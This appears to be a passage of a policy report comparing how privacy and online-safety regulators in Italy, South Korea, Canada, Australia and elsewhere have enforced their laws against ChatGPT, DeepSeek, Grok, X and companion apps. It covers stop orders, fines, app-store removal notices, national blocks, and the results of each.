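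In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine. ADVANT Nctm, an Italian law firm, lists the alleged breaches: OpenAI had not reported the data breach to the Garante, had no legal basis for training its models, had an inadequate privacy policy, had no age verification and had not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered. The Garante now ordered a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. By that figure, OpenAI's Italian revenue was less than €1 million, yet the company had changed its service within four weeks to get back into the country. It presumably cared more about future customers and about what the rest of Europe might do.

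The Court of Rome suspended OpenAI's fine in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it a year later. The judge decided the case on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. PPC Land (2026) reported that the ruling was based on a procedural point and did not clear OpenAI of the breaches.

OpenAI escaped its Italian fine because the court found that Italy had no right to judge the company. Under the GDPR, the regulator where a company has its main European office leads on cases that affect several countries. OpenAI had no office in the EU when Italy's regulator, the Garante, opened its case, so any national regulator could act. But by February 2024 OpenAI had put an Irish subsidiary in charge of European users' data, and the Garante did not decide on the fine until that November. X Corp could not escape an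 Australian notice by merging, and OpenAI's defence would not work in Australia or Canada either, because they do not share their privacy cases with other countries in this way.

Italy can still act quickly when another country's regulator leads a case, because the GDPR lets national regulators order urgent measures lasting up to three months.

The Garante's third stop order had the least visible effect. In January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what data the company collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after asking, the Garante barred it from processing Italian users' data (Fortune, 2025). The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italy's consumer regulator opened a case against DeepSeek that June, which suggests that Italians could still reach the chatbot. DeepSeek cooperated in that case, perhaps because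 it was more willing to add a warning below the chat window than to accept that the GDPR governed everything it did with data.

### South Korea and DeepSeek

South Korea got further with DeepSeek in the same months. The company launched there in January 2025, and the Personal Information Protection Commission soon began asking about its data practices. On 15 February the app was removed from Apple's and Google's Korean app stores. PBS reported that DeepSeek had agreed to pause downloads while it improved its privacy protections. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the service on a personal computer, so the pause limited growth more than use.

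The commission announced its findings on 24 April. DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies abroad without proper consent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). It had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano, a Chinese cloud company, saying this was to improve security and the user experience. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts on 10 April, BGR reported.

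The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had transferred, appoint a representative in Korea and tighten its security. If a company accepts such recommendations within ten days, they have the force of a formal correction order, and the company must report on its progress within 60 days, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). This is useful to a regulator dealing with a company abroad, because the company's consent takes the place of a contested ruling.

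Downloads resumed on 28 April, after about ten weeks. DeepSeek had published a Korean-language privacy policy and revised some of its terms. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it accepted the recommendations only in part, though BGR presumed it had met every demand. Korea settled for partial compliance, but obtained it from a company that had recently told Italy that Italian law did not apply to it.

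### Canada's findings on TikTok, OpenAI and Grok

Canada's federal privacy commissioner investigated TikTok jointly with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, which have their own privacy laws for business. They began in February 2023 and reported in September 2025. TikTok was removing about 500,000 underage accounts a year in Canada, but the regulators found that its age checks were inadequate and that it had collected data from large numbers of children and used it to target content and advertising. TikTok disagreed with the findings but promised to improve its age checks and to stop letting advertisers target under-18s, except by broad categories such as language. These promises are separate from the binding commitments that resulted from the national security review.

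The same four regulators began examining ChatGPT in spring 2023 and published their findings in May 2026. By then OpenAI had retired both models they had studied, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI had copied more than 99% of its main training data from the open internet, including social media and discussion forums. OpenAI argued that people had implicitly consented, but the federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators rejected this because the data included health conditions, political views and details about children, and because nobody posting on a forum at the time would have expected to help train a chatbot. They also found that OpenAI had not tested how accurately ChatGPT described real people, and had not warned users clearly enough that its answers could be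 wrong.

OpenAI disagreed with most of this but built a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in its training data. It promised that within three months it would warn people using ChatGPT without an account that their chats might train its models, and that within six months it would test a safeguard for the children of public figures. It also promised quarterly reports.

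From the same facts, the regulators reached different conclusions.

| Regulator | Conclusion on OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Federal | Complaint justified; resolved if OpenAI keeps its promises |
| British Columbia and Alberta | Complaint justified; unresolved, because OpenAI cannot get consent for data copied from the web |
| Quebec | Resolved on some issues if OpenAI keeps its promises; unresolved on consent and retention of data |

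The federal commissioner was satisfied partly because the public knows more about AI training than it did in 2022, which has changed people's reasonable expectations. A company can therefore benefit from moving first, since OpenAI's own conduct helped make the practice familiar. British Columbia and Alberta had less room to interpret their laws and concluded that ChatGPT's models still breach them. Taken literally, that conclusion would mean ChatGPT has to leave both provinces. Both regulators chose to join the recommendations, although British Columbia had issued a binding order against Clearview AI, a much less popular company.

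The Grok investigation was quicker. The commissioner was already investigating X when he widened his inquiry in January 2026 to cover the sexualized images that people were making with the chatbot, and he reported on 11 June. Legal reach was not difficult to show because X had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada and xAI about 1.3 million, and both sold subscriptions there, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

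The companies argued that users were responsible because they wrote the prompts. The commissioner replied that X and xAI had built, hosted and profited from the tool. He held that a fake nude image is personal information about the woman it depicts, even though it is false, and that the companies needed her express consent. He also held that the practice failed a separate test under the federal law, PIPEDA, because no reasonable person would consider it appropriate. X said its fixes had roughly halved the violations but gave no starting figure. It had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, while one estimate put the number of such images worldwide at three million in eleven days.

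The Canadian commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, but accepted annual outside audits, quarterly reports and regular checks for such images. He recorded the complaint as justified and unresolved. Other governments had blocked Grok outright in January, but he had no power to do so.

### Six years in court with Facebook

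Canada's Privacy Commissioner "is not empowered to issue orders" under current law, according to his office's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). He can't impose fines either. If a company rejects his recommendations, he can ask the Federal Court to hear the matter afresh. The court can order the company to change its practices and pay damages to the complainant, but it can't fine the company for misusing data.

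The commissioner's case against Facebook shows how long enforcement can take. It concerns the app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Only 272 Canadians installed the app, but it may have exposed the data of more than 600,000, according to CIPPIC (2026), a legal clinic that took part in the appeal. The commissioner found against Facebook in 2019 and went to court in early 2020. A judge dismissed the case in April 2023 (Tech Newsday, *Federal court backs Facebook in fight with Canada's privacy commissioner*, 2023). The Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2024, and the Supreme Court of Canada heard Facebook's appeal on 19 March 2026. In late October 2026, Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026) still treated the case as undecided.

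Canada's Competition Bureau settled with Facebook over closely related conduct three months after the privacy commissioner sued. In Australia, where the privacy regulator can ask a court for penalties, Meta agreed in December 2024 to pay A$50 million, mostly to compensate users, after nearly five years of litigation. Both regulators could threaten to make Facebook pay a large sum, while Canada's privacy commissioner could threaten only a court order to change practices that Facebook had mostly changed already.

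The commissioner generally has a year after a report to start court proceedings, so he could do so against X and xAI until about June 2027. If the case took as long as the Facebook one, a final ruling would come around 2033.

### Would Bill C-36 change this?

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, on 15 June 2026 to replace the federal privacy law. The bill would allow binding orders, according to MLT Aikins' *Implications of Canada's proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for organizations*. The law firm Gowling WLG says administrative penalties could reach the higher of C$10 million and 3% of global revenue, and fines for some offences could reach the higher of C$25 million and 5% of global revenue.

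With those powers, the commissioner could have ordered X and xAI to suspend Grok's image tool instead of only recommending it, and given them a daily incentive to comply. But the bill would transfer responsibility for private-sector privacy, including the power to issue such orders, from the commissioner to the regulator that Bill C-34 would create. That regulator would be renamed the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. Geist (2026) objected in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* that this pushes out the experienced regulator and overloads the new one.

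A single regulator with both privacy and safety powers could deal with a missing age check on a companion app in one case, since it is both a privacy problem and a safety problem. The drawback is delay, because the commission would have to hire staff and write safety rules for chatbots while taking over all privacy complaints against private companies under federal law. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) gives Geist's estimate that the law would not take effect until about 2030. Parliament had not passed the bill when it returned in September (Rijo, 2026, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*).

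The new penalties would be no easier than those in Bill C-34 to collect from a small companion app with nothing in Canada.

### Results by type of power

| Case | Power used | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Replika | Stop order, then fine | Fine 2 years 3 months after the order | €5 million; appeal pending in May 2025 |
| Italy, ChatGPT | Stop order, then fine | Back after 4 weeks; fine after 21 months | Changes made; fine annulled |
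| Italy, DeepSeek | Stop order | 2 days from first inquiry | Company denied that EU law applied |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | Paused downloads, recommendations | 10 weeks | Partial changes; downloads resumed |
| Canada, TikTok | Recommendations | 2 years 7 months | Promises on age checks and advertising |
| Canada, OpenAI | Recommendations | 3 years | Promises; unresolved in three provinces |
| Canada, Grok | Recommendations | 5 months | Main recommendation refused; audits accepted |
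| Canada, Facebook | Court case | Over 6 years | Supreme Court ruling awaited in October 2026 |

Companies moved fastest when they had lost access to a market and wanted it back. OpenAI gave Italians a clearer notice about training in April 2023, but Canada's regulators did not get a promise of a similar notice for people using ChatGPT without an account until May 2026. The Canadian regulators investigated more deeply, interviewing OpenAI's staff and examining its internal tests. It is hard to know how many of OpenAI's changes they caused, because the company was also answering European regulators and made many of the changes before the Canadian regulators reported.

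Unlike a slow investigation, a stop order cuts off every user in the country before anyone has tested the allegations, and Italy's case against ChatGPT ended without a court ruling on them. Its effectiveness also depends on whether the company wants to return. DeepSeek apparently wanted to return to Korea but showed less sign of wanting to return to Italy.

### Where privacy law stops

Privacy law governs what a company does with data, so it applies to what a chatbot writes only when the writing involves the company's use of data. Suppose a companion app gets an adult's valid consent, stores her messages securely and deletes them on request, but its chatbot tells her every evening that her friends don't understand her. A privacy regulator would struggle to identify a breach of privacy law.

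The Replika case had the same limit. The Garante was worried about what the chatbot might say to children, but the breaches it found concerned legal bases, privacy notices and age checks. Luka could have fixed all of them without changing the chatbot's replies to adults. Even so, the Garante treated a missing age check as a breach three years before Australia's codes began to require one.

The finding on Grok came closest to regulating content. Privacy law applied because the harmful output was itself personal information about a real woman. A message encouraging a user to harm himself is much harder to classify as personal information. In the OpenAI report, Canada's regulators mentioned foreseeable harms "beyond privacy that are outside of the mandate of the Offices".

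PIPEDA's test of what a reasonable person would consider appropriate might apply more broadly. A regulator could argue that it is inappropriate to use what a lonely teenager confides to find ways to keep him talking, but nobody made that argument in these cases. The commissioner's Children's Privacy Code, published in October 2026, explains how he interprets the existing law on children's data, but it is guidance and creates no new obligations.

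Privacy law can also conflict with safety. Age checks collect face scans or identity documents from people who would otherwise have stayed anonymous. Deleting old conversations protects users but destroys the best evidence of what a chatbot told someone who later died. British Columbia's privacy order for OpenAI's documents on the Tumbler Ridge shooting may matter more than any fine, though the company is contesting it.

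## Can app stores and search engines be made to enforce the law?

If the law gives it the power, a regulator can make an app store or search engine cut off a service whose provider ignores the regulator's letters. Australia has had a narrow version of this power since 2022, and gained a stronger one for nudify services when the Digital Duty of Care Act passed. Its regulator, eSafety, has threatened to use such powers but has not announced an order to Apple or Google against a particular AI service. Most of the evidence on how the two companies respond therefore comes from warnings, requests and bad publicity.

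### Why the gatekeepers would obey

Australians get almost all their iPhone apps from Apple's store and most of their Android apps from Google's, and Google handles about nine in ten Australian web searches. Both companies have Australian offices, staff and revenue, so the chance of collecting a fine from them (p in the first section's algebra) is close to one.

Obeying also costs Apple and Google very little. The small companion app in the earlier example earns A$400,000 a year in Australia. If all of that came through their stores, they would together make A$60,000 at the 15% commission they charge small developers, and neither would risk a multimillion-dollar penalty for that amount.

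The regulator also avoids much of the work that makes foreign cases slow, because it can serve an order on a company in Sydney that can act even if the app's provider never replies.

### The notices in the 2021 Act

Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* lets eSafety issue link deletion notices to search engines and app removal notices to app stores, which then have 24 hours to comply. Both kinds of notice cover only "class 1" material, roughly what Australian censors would ban outright, such as child sexual abuse material or instructions for terrorism.

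The preconditions are strict. eSafety can issue a link deletion notice only if it is satisfied that, on at least two occasions in the past 12 months, Australians could reach class 1 material through the search engine. In the same period, it must also have sent at least one removal notice about such material that the recipient ignored. The conditions for an app removal notice are similar, and the app must be one that "facilitates the posting" of class 1 material. That wording suits a social network, but a companion chatbot writes to one user in private, so its provider could argue that the app does not facilitate posting.

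These limits weakened the threat eSafety made in May 2026 against the Argentina-based nudify service. eSafety warned that it might issue "delisting notices to search engine providers that help facilitate access to the site". But it alleged that the service lacked an age check for pornography, most of which is not class 1 material. On the Act's wording, eSafety could issue delisting notices only if it had found class 1 material on the site and ordered its removal, and the provider had ignored the order.

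### Codes that bind the gatekeepers

App stores and search engines also have their own industry codes. The search engine code on age-restricted material took effect in December 2025. It broadly requires search engines to check the ages of signed-in users and to filter pornography and extreme violence for those who are probably children. The matching code for app stores took effect on 9 March 2026, the same day as the code for chatbots.

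Apple told developers in February 2026 that it would stop Australians from downloading apps rated 18+ until it had confirmed that they were adults. This helps tiny providers, because an app rated 18+ gets a free age check at the store. But Apple warned developers that they might still have duties of their own, and the store's check doesn't cover people who use the same chatbot on a website.

The codes will end when the duty of care starts in late 2027, but the duty will also bind gatekeepers. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) lists app stores, search engines, hosts and internet providers among the services the duty would cover. The September draft also covered companies that make or supply equipment for using these services, which would include phones.

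An app store will therefore owe the same duty as a chatbot provider. eSafety could argue that a store breaches this duty by continuing to list a companion app after eSafety has published evidence that the app encourages self-harm. The store would answer that only the developer controls what the chatbot writes. A store that lost this argument could face the new maximum penalty of 5% of global revenue, which for Apple would be about US$20 billion.

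Britain plans to require protections on the phone itself. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) announced legislation to make technology companies strengthen protections on devices and platforms, so that children cannot take, share or view nude images. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*, reports that child safety groups support the plan while privacy experts warn that it involves scanning. A block on the phone would work whichever website or app a child used, including a nudify site that no regulator had found, but the phone would have to examine private pictures.

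### The new power over nudify services

Section 86B of the Australian Government's September draft dropped the old preconditions where eSafety had reasonable grounds to believe that an app or website was designed or used mainly to generate fake nude material. eSafety could then order an app store or search engine to remove the app, links to it, and advertising or information about it. The store or search engine had to comply as far as it was able within 24 hours, unless eSafety allowed longer.

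eSafety could make its case even if the provider had broken no rule, and it did not need to write to the provider, test its age checks or find any illegal image. For a service like the Argentine one, whose purpose is obvious from its home page, the case could be ready in a day.

The draft's maximum penalty was 6,000 penalty units, or A$10.92 million for a company, and each further day the store failed to comply could count as another breach. eSafety could also issue the store an infringement notice, accept an undertaking from it or seek an injunction against it.

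Parliament kept the core of this power. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the commissioner can now have nudify apps and content removed. According to Telecompaper, the power covers apps and websites "predominantly designed or used" to generate fake nudes, which matches the draft's test. It also mentions "blocking notices", so the final Act may go beyond removing apps and links. The final penalty may also differ, since Parliament raised penalties elsewhere in the bill.

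The draft also made link deletion notices easier to use and extended them to cyberbullying of children, intimate images and serious abuse of adults. eSafety would first have to send a removal notice about the material, but could then issue a link deletion notice without waiting for anyone to ignore the first. The table compares the powers.

| Notice | Recipient | Main conditions | Maximum for a company |
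|---|---|---|---|
| Link deletion (2021 Act) | Search engine | Class 1 material reachable twice in 12 months; a removal notice ignored | A$910,000 |
| App removal (2021 Act) | App store | App helps people post class 1 material; a removal notice ignored | A$910,000 |
| Link deletion for bullying, intimate images or adult abuse (2026 draft) | Search engine | A removal notice already sent; the order is appropriate | A$10.92 million |
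| Fake nude removal notice (2026 draft) | App store or search engine | Reasonable grounds to believe the service is mainly for fake nudes | A$10.92 million |

The new notice does not cover general products that also make fake nudes. It therefore excludes Grok, which is mainly a chatbot, even though people have used it to make millions of fake nudes. The notice also excludes companion apps, however dangerous their conversations.

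Canada has no equivalent, and Bill C-34 would not create one. A victim would have to go to court to get an order like the one that made Google drop Datalink's websites. British Columbia has a quicker procedure for individual intimate images, including fakes. A provincial tribunal can order an internet company to remove an image or take it out of search results, and in 2025 it ordered X to pay a C$100,000 penalty for hiding an image from users in Canada but not elsewhere. These orders help the person in the image, but the tool that made it can keep operating.

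### What pressure on the stores has produced

In early March 2026, a week before the codes began to apply to chatbots, eSafety said it could act against gatekeepers such as search engines and app stores if AI services did not comply. Reuters had looked at 50 popular AI chat products and found that most had taken no visible step towards compliance. eSafety's published record for the rest of the year contains no action against a store or search engine over a chatbot. The warning may still have had some effect, because a store that expects an order can privately ask a developer to fix its app.

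The under-16 account rule produced a clearer result. The eSafety commissioner told senators in May that some major social media apps had raised their age rating on Apple's Australian store from 13+ to 16+. eSafety pointed out that this helps parents who use parental controls, because the phone can then block the download. It does not remove apps already installed, and it has no effect where the controls are off. The apps' owners set these ratings by answering Apple's questions, so the change is better evidence of pressure on the platforms than on the store.

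App stores can also supply evidence, now that eSafety can demand documents from third parties. A store knows how many Australians downloaded an app and how the developer answered the store's questions about its content.

#### Berlin's request over DeepSeek

In the best-documented request to app stores over a chatbot, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June 2025. Kamp had asked DeepSeek in May to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop sending users' data to China or show that the data was properly protected there. DeepSeek did none of these things. It had no office in the EU, so a fine would have been very hard to collect.

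Kamp used Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify an online service of illegal content it hosts. The company must then consider the notice promptly and decide for itself how to respond. Google said it was reviewing the request, but neither company appears to have removed the app.

Apple and Google could refuse fairly safely, because a notice under Article 16 puts a company at legal risk mainly when the illegality is clear without detailed legal examination. A picture of child abuse easily meets that test, but lawyers could spend months on whether China protects German users' data as well as EU law requires. Apple and Google also had much more to lose by removing DeepSeek than by removing a nudify app, because DeepSeek was one of the most downloaded apps in the world and removing it at one German regulator's request would have invited similar requests from others.

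Korea did better with DeepSeek in the same year because the company itself agreed to pause downloads. Berlin's experience suggests that a smaller country should not expect app stores to act on a request in a contested case, so it needs the power to order them to.

### Hosts, payment firms and model suppliers

Small AI services depend on other companies too. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 nudify websites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 54 let people sign in with a Google account. All three companies do business in Australia and Canada.

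eSafety can already order a host to remove class 1 material, and hosts will come under the duty of care. Removing a host is often a temporary setback, though. Cloudflare stopped protecting Kiwi Farms in September 2022, and the forum was back online through other suppliers within weeks.

Payment firms are harder to replace, at least for services that depend on subscriptions. In May 2025 Civitai, an American site where people share image-generating models, banned models of real people under pressure from its payment processors, without any regulator ordering it to. eSafety has no specific power over payment firms, and the draft's list of online services did not include them, so Australia could only ask them to cooperate or use a court order to divert money already owed to a provider.

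The company that supplies the AI model may have the most control over an app. Many small apps send each message to a larger company's model and pay for the answer. In November 2025 an American consumer group found that a talking teddy bear sold by FoloToy, a company in Singapore, would discuss sexual topics and where to find knives. OpenAI, whose model the toy used, suspended FoloToy's access, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear during a safety review. FoloToy had little choice, since the bear could not talk without a model. A regulator in a smaller country could send its test results to the supplier, whose terms usually ban sexual content involving children. This would not work against an app that runs an openly released model on rented servers.

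eSafety has had one success with a company that distributes such open models. Hugging Face, an American platform where developers publish them, changed its terms in 2025 after eSafety warned that Australians were misusing some of them. Account holders must now take steps to stop people from using the models they upload to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must act on breaches it learns of, and eSafety can seek penalties if it does not. The gain is real but modest, because anyone who has already downloaded a model can keep using it and changing it. eSafety announced the change alongside the withdrawal of a nudify provider whose services drew about 100,000 Australian visits a month, according to Medianet (2025).

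### Websites stay online

Removing an app from a store does not close the service. People who have the app can usually keep using it, Android users can install it from elsewhere, and most companion and nudify services also run as websites. Removing a website from search results hides it from people looking for that type of service, but those who know the address can type it in, and others will find it through a friend, a group chat or an advertisement on a social network. A delisted site can also reopen at a new address, as Datalink did.

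To include removal by an intermediary in the first section's formula, let s be the share of a provider's national revenue that comes through that intermediary. Removal then costs the provider sV rather than the whole market, V. If the companion app earns A$400,000 in Australia and 60% of it comes through the app stores, certain removal would cost the provider A$240,000. Compliance costs A$300,000, so the provider would lose less by accepting removal and continuing through its website. If it could comply by extending an existing age check to Australia for A$50,000, a 21% chance of removal would be enough to make it do so.

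Removal protects some people even when the provider still does not comply. A 13-year-old who hears about a nudify service at school may give up if a search finds nothing. The benefit should be largest for casual and younger users and smallest for someone determined to harm a particular classmate. eSafety already publishes estimates of Australian traffic, so it could measure the effect by comparing visits to the Argentine site before and after a delisting order.

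### Removing too much

Because obeying costs stores little, they also have little reason to defend an app that a regulator has misjudged. A store that expected to make A$60,000 from an app and faced an A$10.92 million penalty for keeping it would remove the app if it thought there was even a 1% chance of having to pay.

Pressure on intermediaries can also affect lawful content, as a case involving payment firms shows. In July 2025 an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, urged payment firms to stop serving shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. Itch.io, a shop for independent games, responded to the payment firms' concerns by hiding all its adult titles from search while it reviewed them, including many that were lawful and unrelated to the complaint.

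The draft's safeguards were weak. A tribunal could review a removal notice, and the draft did not limit applications to the store, so an app's developer could probably apply. But eSafety did not have to tell the developer about the notice. The power to remove "information about" a service was also broad. Read literally, it could cover a news report on a nudify site or a page advising victims, though eSafety would have no reason to use it that way.

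For nudify services the risk is tolerable, because almost nobody has a good reason to use one. The commissioner said she struggled to see "a positive use case" for them. A similar power over companion apps would be harder to justify, because adults use them lawfully and an app's danger depends on its design and its users. A fair version would let eSafety order removal only after the provider had ignored a direction to comply, and would restore the app once the provider complied.

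### Apps the stores depend on

Two events in January 2026 show how much an app's size affects whether app stores remove it. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported finding 55 nudify apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Apple said it had removed 28 of them, and Google suspended others. Earlier that month, three US senators had asked both companies to remove X and Grok because people were using them to make sexualized images, but both apps stayed in the stores.

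Apple and Google are also competitors or partners of the companies they would have to police. Google owns Gemini, and Apple has agreed to use Google's models in Siri. xAI sued Apple in 2025, alleging that Apple favored ChatGPT in its store. If Apple removed xAI's chatbot, Grok, without a clear legal order, xAI would call it an abuse of market power. A regulator that wanted Gemini removed from Google's store would be acting against Gemini's own developer.

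Apple and Google could also contest an order, as Google did for years over Datalink. They are American companies, and the US government would probably get involved if an order targeted a large American chatbot. But unlike 4chan, they have Australian businesses through which an Australian court could punish them for refusing to comply.

Competition law may weaken the method over time. In August 2025 the Federal Court of Australia found that Apple and Google had misused their market power in app distribution and payments. If Australians start using many app stores, they may pay lower prices, but eSafety will have to send its notices to more companies, some of which may have no office in Australia.

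## What happens when a country blocks a service or a company withdraws?

Defiant companies that wanted to return to a market have made concessions within weeks of being blocked. X obeyed Brazil's Supreme Court 39 days after the court blocked it. Malaysia restored access to X's chatbot, Grok, after 12 days and Indonesia after 22, following promises from the company about the chatbot. A company that withdraws by choice is much harder to influence. Meta has kept news off Facebook and Instagram in Canada since August 2023 and appears to have lost very little by doing so.

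### How a national block works

A government usually blocks a service by ordering local internet providers to stop connecting customers to it. A provider can do this in several ways:

- refuse to look up the site's name, so the browser never learns the numeric address of its server;
- drop all traffic to that address;
- read the site's name as an encrypted connection opens, then cut the connection.

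The government can also order Apple and Google to remove the app from their local stores.

Users can get around a block on name lookups by changing a setting to use another lookup service. Many unrelated sites share a numeric address, so blocking a chatbot's address may also block a bank's site. Newer encryption can hide a site's name from filters that look for it. A VPN defeats all three network methods because the internet provider sees only a connection to the VPN company.

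People quickly look for VPNs when a service disappears. On the first working day after OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT in 2023, Google's index of VPN searches was 52.2 points above its expected level, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). More Italians also used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that disguises a user's location. These figures do not measure how many people got back into ChatGPT.

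### X in Brazil

The Brazilian dispute was about court orders to suspend accounts, not a safety duty, but the court faced the same problem as a safety regulator. Human Rights Watch (2024) traces the shutdown to accounts that harassed a federal police officer and published photographs of his family. The officer had worked on investigations led by Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes. For three weeks X neither obeyed the orders nor appealed. The court fined the company and threatened to jail its local representatives. On 17 August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office, dismissed the staff and withdrew its legal representative.

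On 30 August Moraes ordered X's suspension. Brazil's telecommunications agency, Anatel, had to pass the order to more than 20,000 telecoms companies, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Primeira Turma do STF tem unanimidade para suspensão do X no Brasil* (2024). The order also covered Apple and Google. To return, X had to suspend the accounts, pay its fines and appoint a representative. A panel of the court backed Moraes unanimously on 2 September. The written opinion of one of the judges, Zanin (2024), relied on a provision of Brazil's civil procedure code that lets courts take whatever coercive measures are needed to enforce their orders.

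Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of X and of Starlink, the satellite internet provider owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Starlink at first told Anatel informally that it would not block X while its money was frozen, then backed down. On 11 September Moraes ordered the transfer of R$18.35 million (US$3.3 million) to the treasury. Just over R$7.2 million came from X and nearly R$11 million from Starlink, according to Saudi Gazette. That covered the fines X owed at that point, so he unfroze the accounts, but he kept the block because X had not met his other conditions.

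A week later, some users in Brazil could reach X again after it began routing its traffic through Cloudflare, where it shared IP addresses with Brazilian banks and other services. X said it had changed suppliers after losing access to its Latin American infrastructure and that the return was inadvertent. The block held on large networks such as Vivo and Claro, but X was reachable through small regional providers, which supply 53% of Brazil's fibre connections, according to La Página's *La Agencia de Telecomunicaciones de Brasil dijo que X incumplió la orden*. Posts on X from Brazil rose from 939,000 on the Tuesday to more than 2 million by late Wednesday afternoon. The court fined X R$5 million a day for two days.

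By the end of September, X had suspended the accounts and reappointed its representative. Its fines totaled R$28.6 million (US$5.2 million), including R$10 million for the leak and R$300,000 for having no representative. X then paid into the wrong bank account, which delayed its return by several days, according to JURIST's *Brazil supreme court rules fine must reach correct account* (2024). Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October.

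#### How much the block reduced use

The best measurements cover political posts. According to FGV Comunicação Rio's *Após queda no volume de postagens, debate político no X retoma*, X carried an average of 616,000 posts a day about Brazilian politics in the month before the block. In the first week of the block, the average fell 77% to 140,000, posted by about 82,000 active users a day, some of whom may have been outside Brazil. In the month after X returned, the average was 482,000, 22% lower than before the block. The volume of posts recovered after several major political events.

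After Brazil blocked X, many users moved to other services. Meyer (2024) reported in *Millions of new users flock to Bluesky* that Bluesky, a rival with about 6.2 million users worldwide, gained another 2 million within days, equal to roughly a tenth of X's Brazilian users. A company that expects to return therefore has reason to do so quickly.

#### Why X gave in

Brazil was X's sixth-biggest market, according to Stabroek News' *Brazil top court lifts Starlink, X bank account freeze* (2024). Human Rights Watch cites Brazilian media reports that Musk backed down because of the effect on Starlink. The size of the market and the effect on Starlink probably both mattered, and nobody outside the companies can say which mattered more. In the first section's formula, Brazil had raised both the chance of collecting a fine (p) and the chance of cutting the company off (b).

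Other countries would find the Starlink part hard to copy. Australian and Canadian courts rarely make one company pay another's debts just because the same person controls both. Most companion apps also have no sister company with local bank accounts.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 over the sexualized images people were making with it. Malaysia followed the next day. Its regulator, the MCMC, had already sent notices to X and xAI demanding stronger safeguards, and the companies' replies had relied mainly on users reporting abuse, according to Michigan Public's *Malaysia, Indonesia become first to block Musk's Grok over AI deepfakes* (2026). The MCMC called the block "preventive and proportionate" and said it would last until effective safeguards were in place. It also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings. The Philippines blocked Grok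 too.

X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced measures to stop the chatbot from undressing real people. The ban on editing photographs in this way applied to all users worldwide. X also said it would geo-block the creation of images of real people in underwear or swimwear in countries where such images are illegal.

The MCMC met X's representatives on 21 January and restored access two days later, after X confirmed that the safeguards were working. Indonesia restored access on 1 February in return for X's written commitment to stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for handling incidents, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). Indonesia said it would suspend Grok again if it found violations.

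The blocks clearly brought X into talks with both governments. It is less clear that they caused the worldwide change, since Britain had opened an investigation and US senators had called for app stores to remove X and Grok. Neither government published a test showing that the safeguards worked. X later told Canada's privacy commissioner that its fixes had roughly halved the violations, which suggests the problem was far from solved when Grok returned.

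Malaysia is the more useful example for Australia and Canada, because its population of about 34 million lies between theirs. It got a meeting and a set of promises in under two weeks, but it acted alongside two neighbours and the company it targeted cooperated. Malaysia blocked only Grok's own website and app, which left X running. If X had refused to act on the Grok built into its social network, Malaysia might have had to block the whole network.

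### Meta's removal of news in Canada

Canada's Online News Act, passed in 2023, requires Google and Meta to pay publishers for news on their services. The law applies only to platforms that make news available, so Meta began removing news for Canadian users in August 2023 and has paid nothing under it. Google negotiated an exemption in return for C$100 million a year.

Publishers lost far more than Meta did. In the first year of Meta's news ban, Canadian outlets lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram, and 43% across all social media, according to *Old News, New Reality* (Parker, Ross and colleagues, 2024). About 30% of the local outlets that had been active on social media (212 of 713) stopped posting there. On Facebook alone, national outlets lost about 64% of their engagement and local ones 85%, according to *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory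 from Scratch* (2025). Larger outlets could rely on readers who already knew them.

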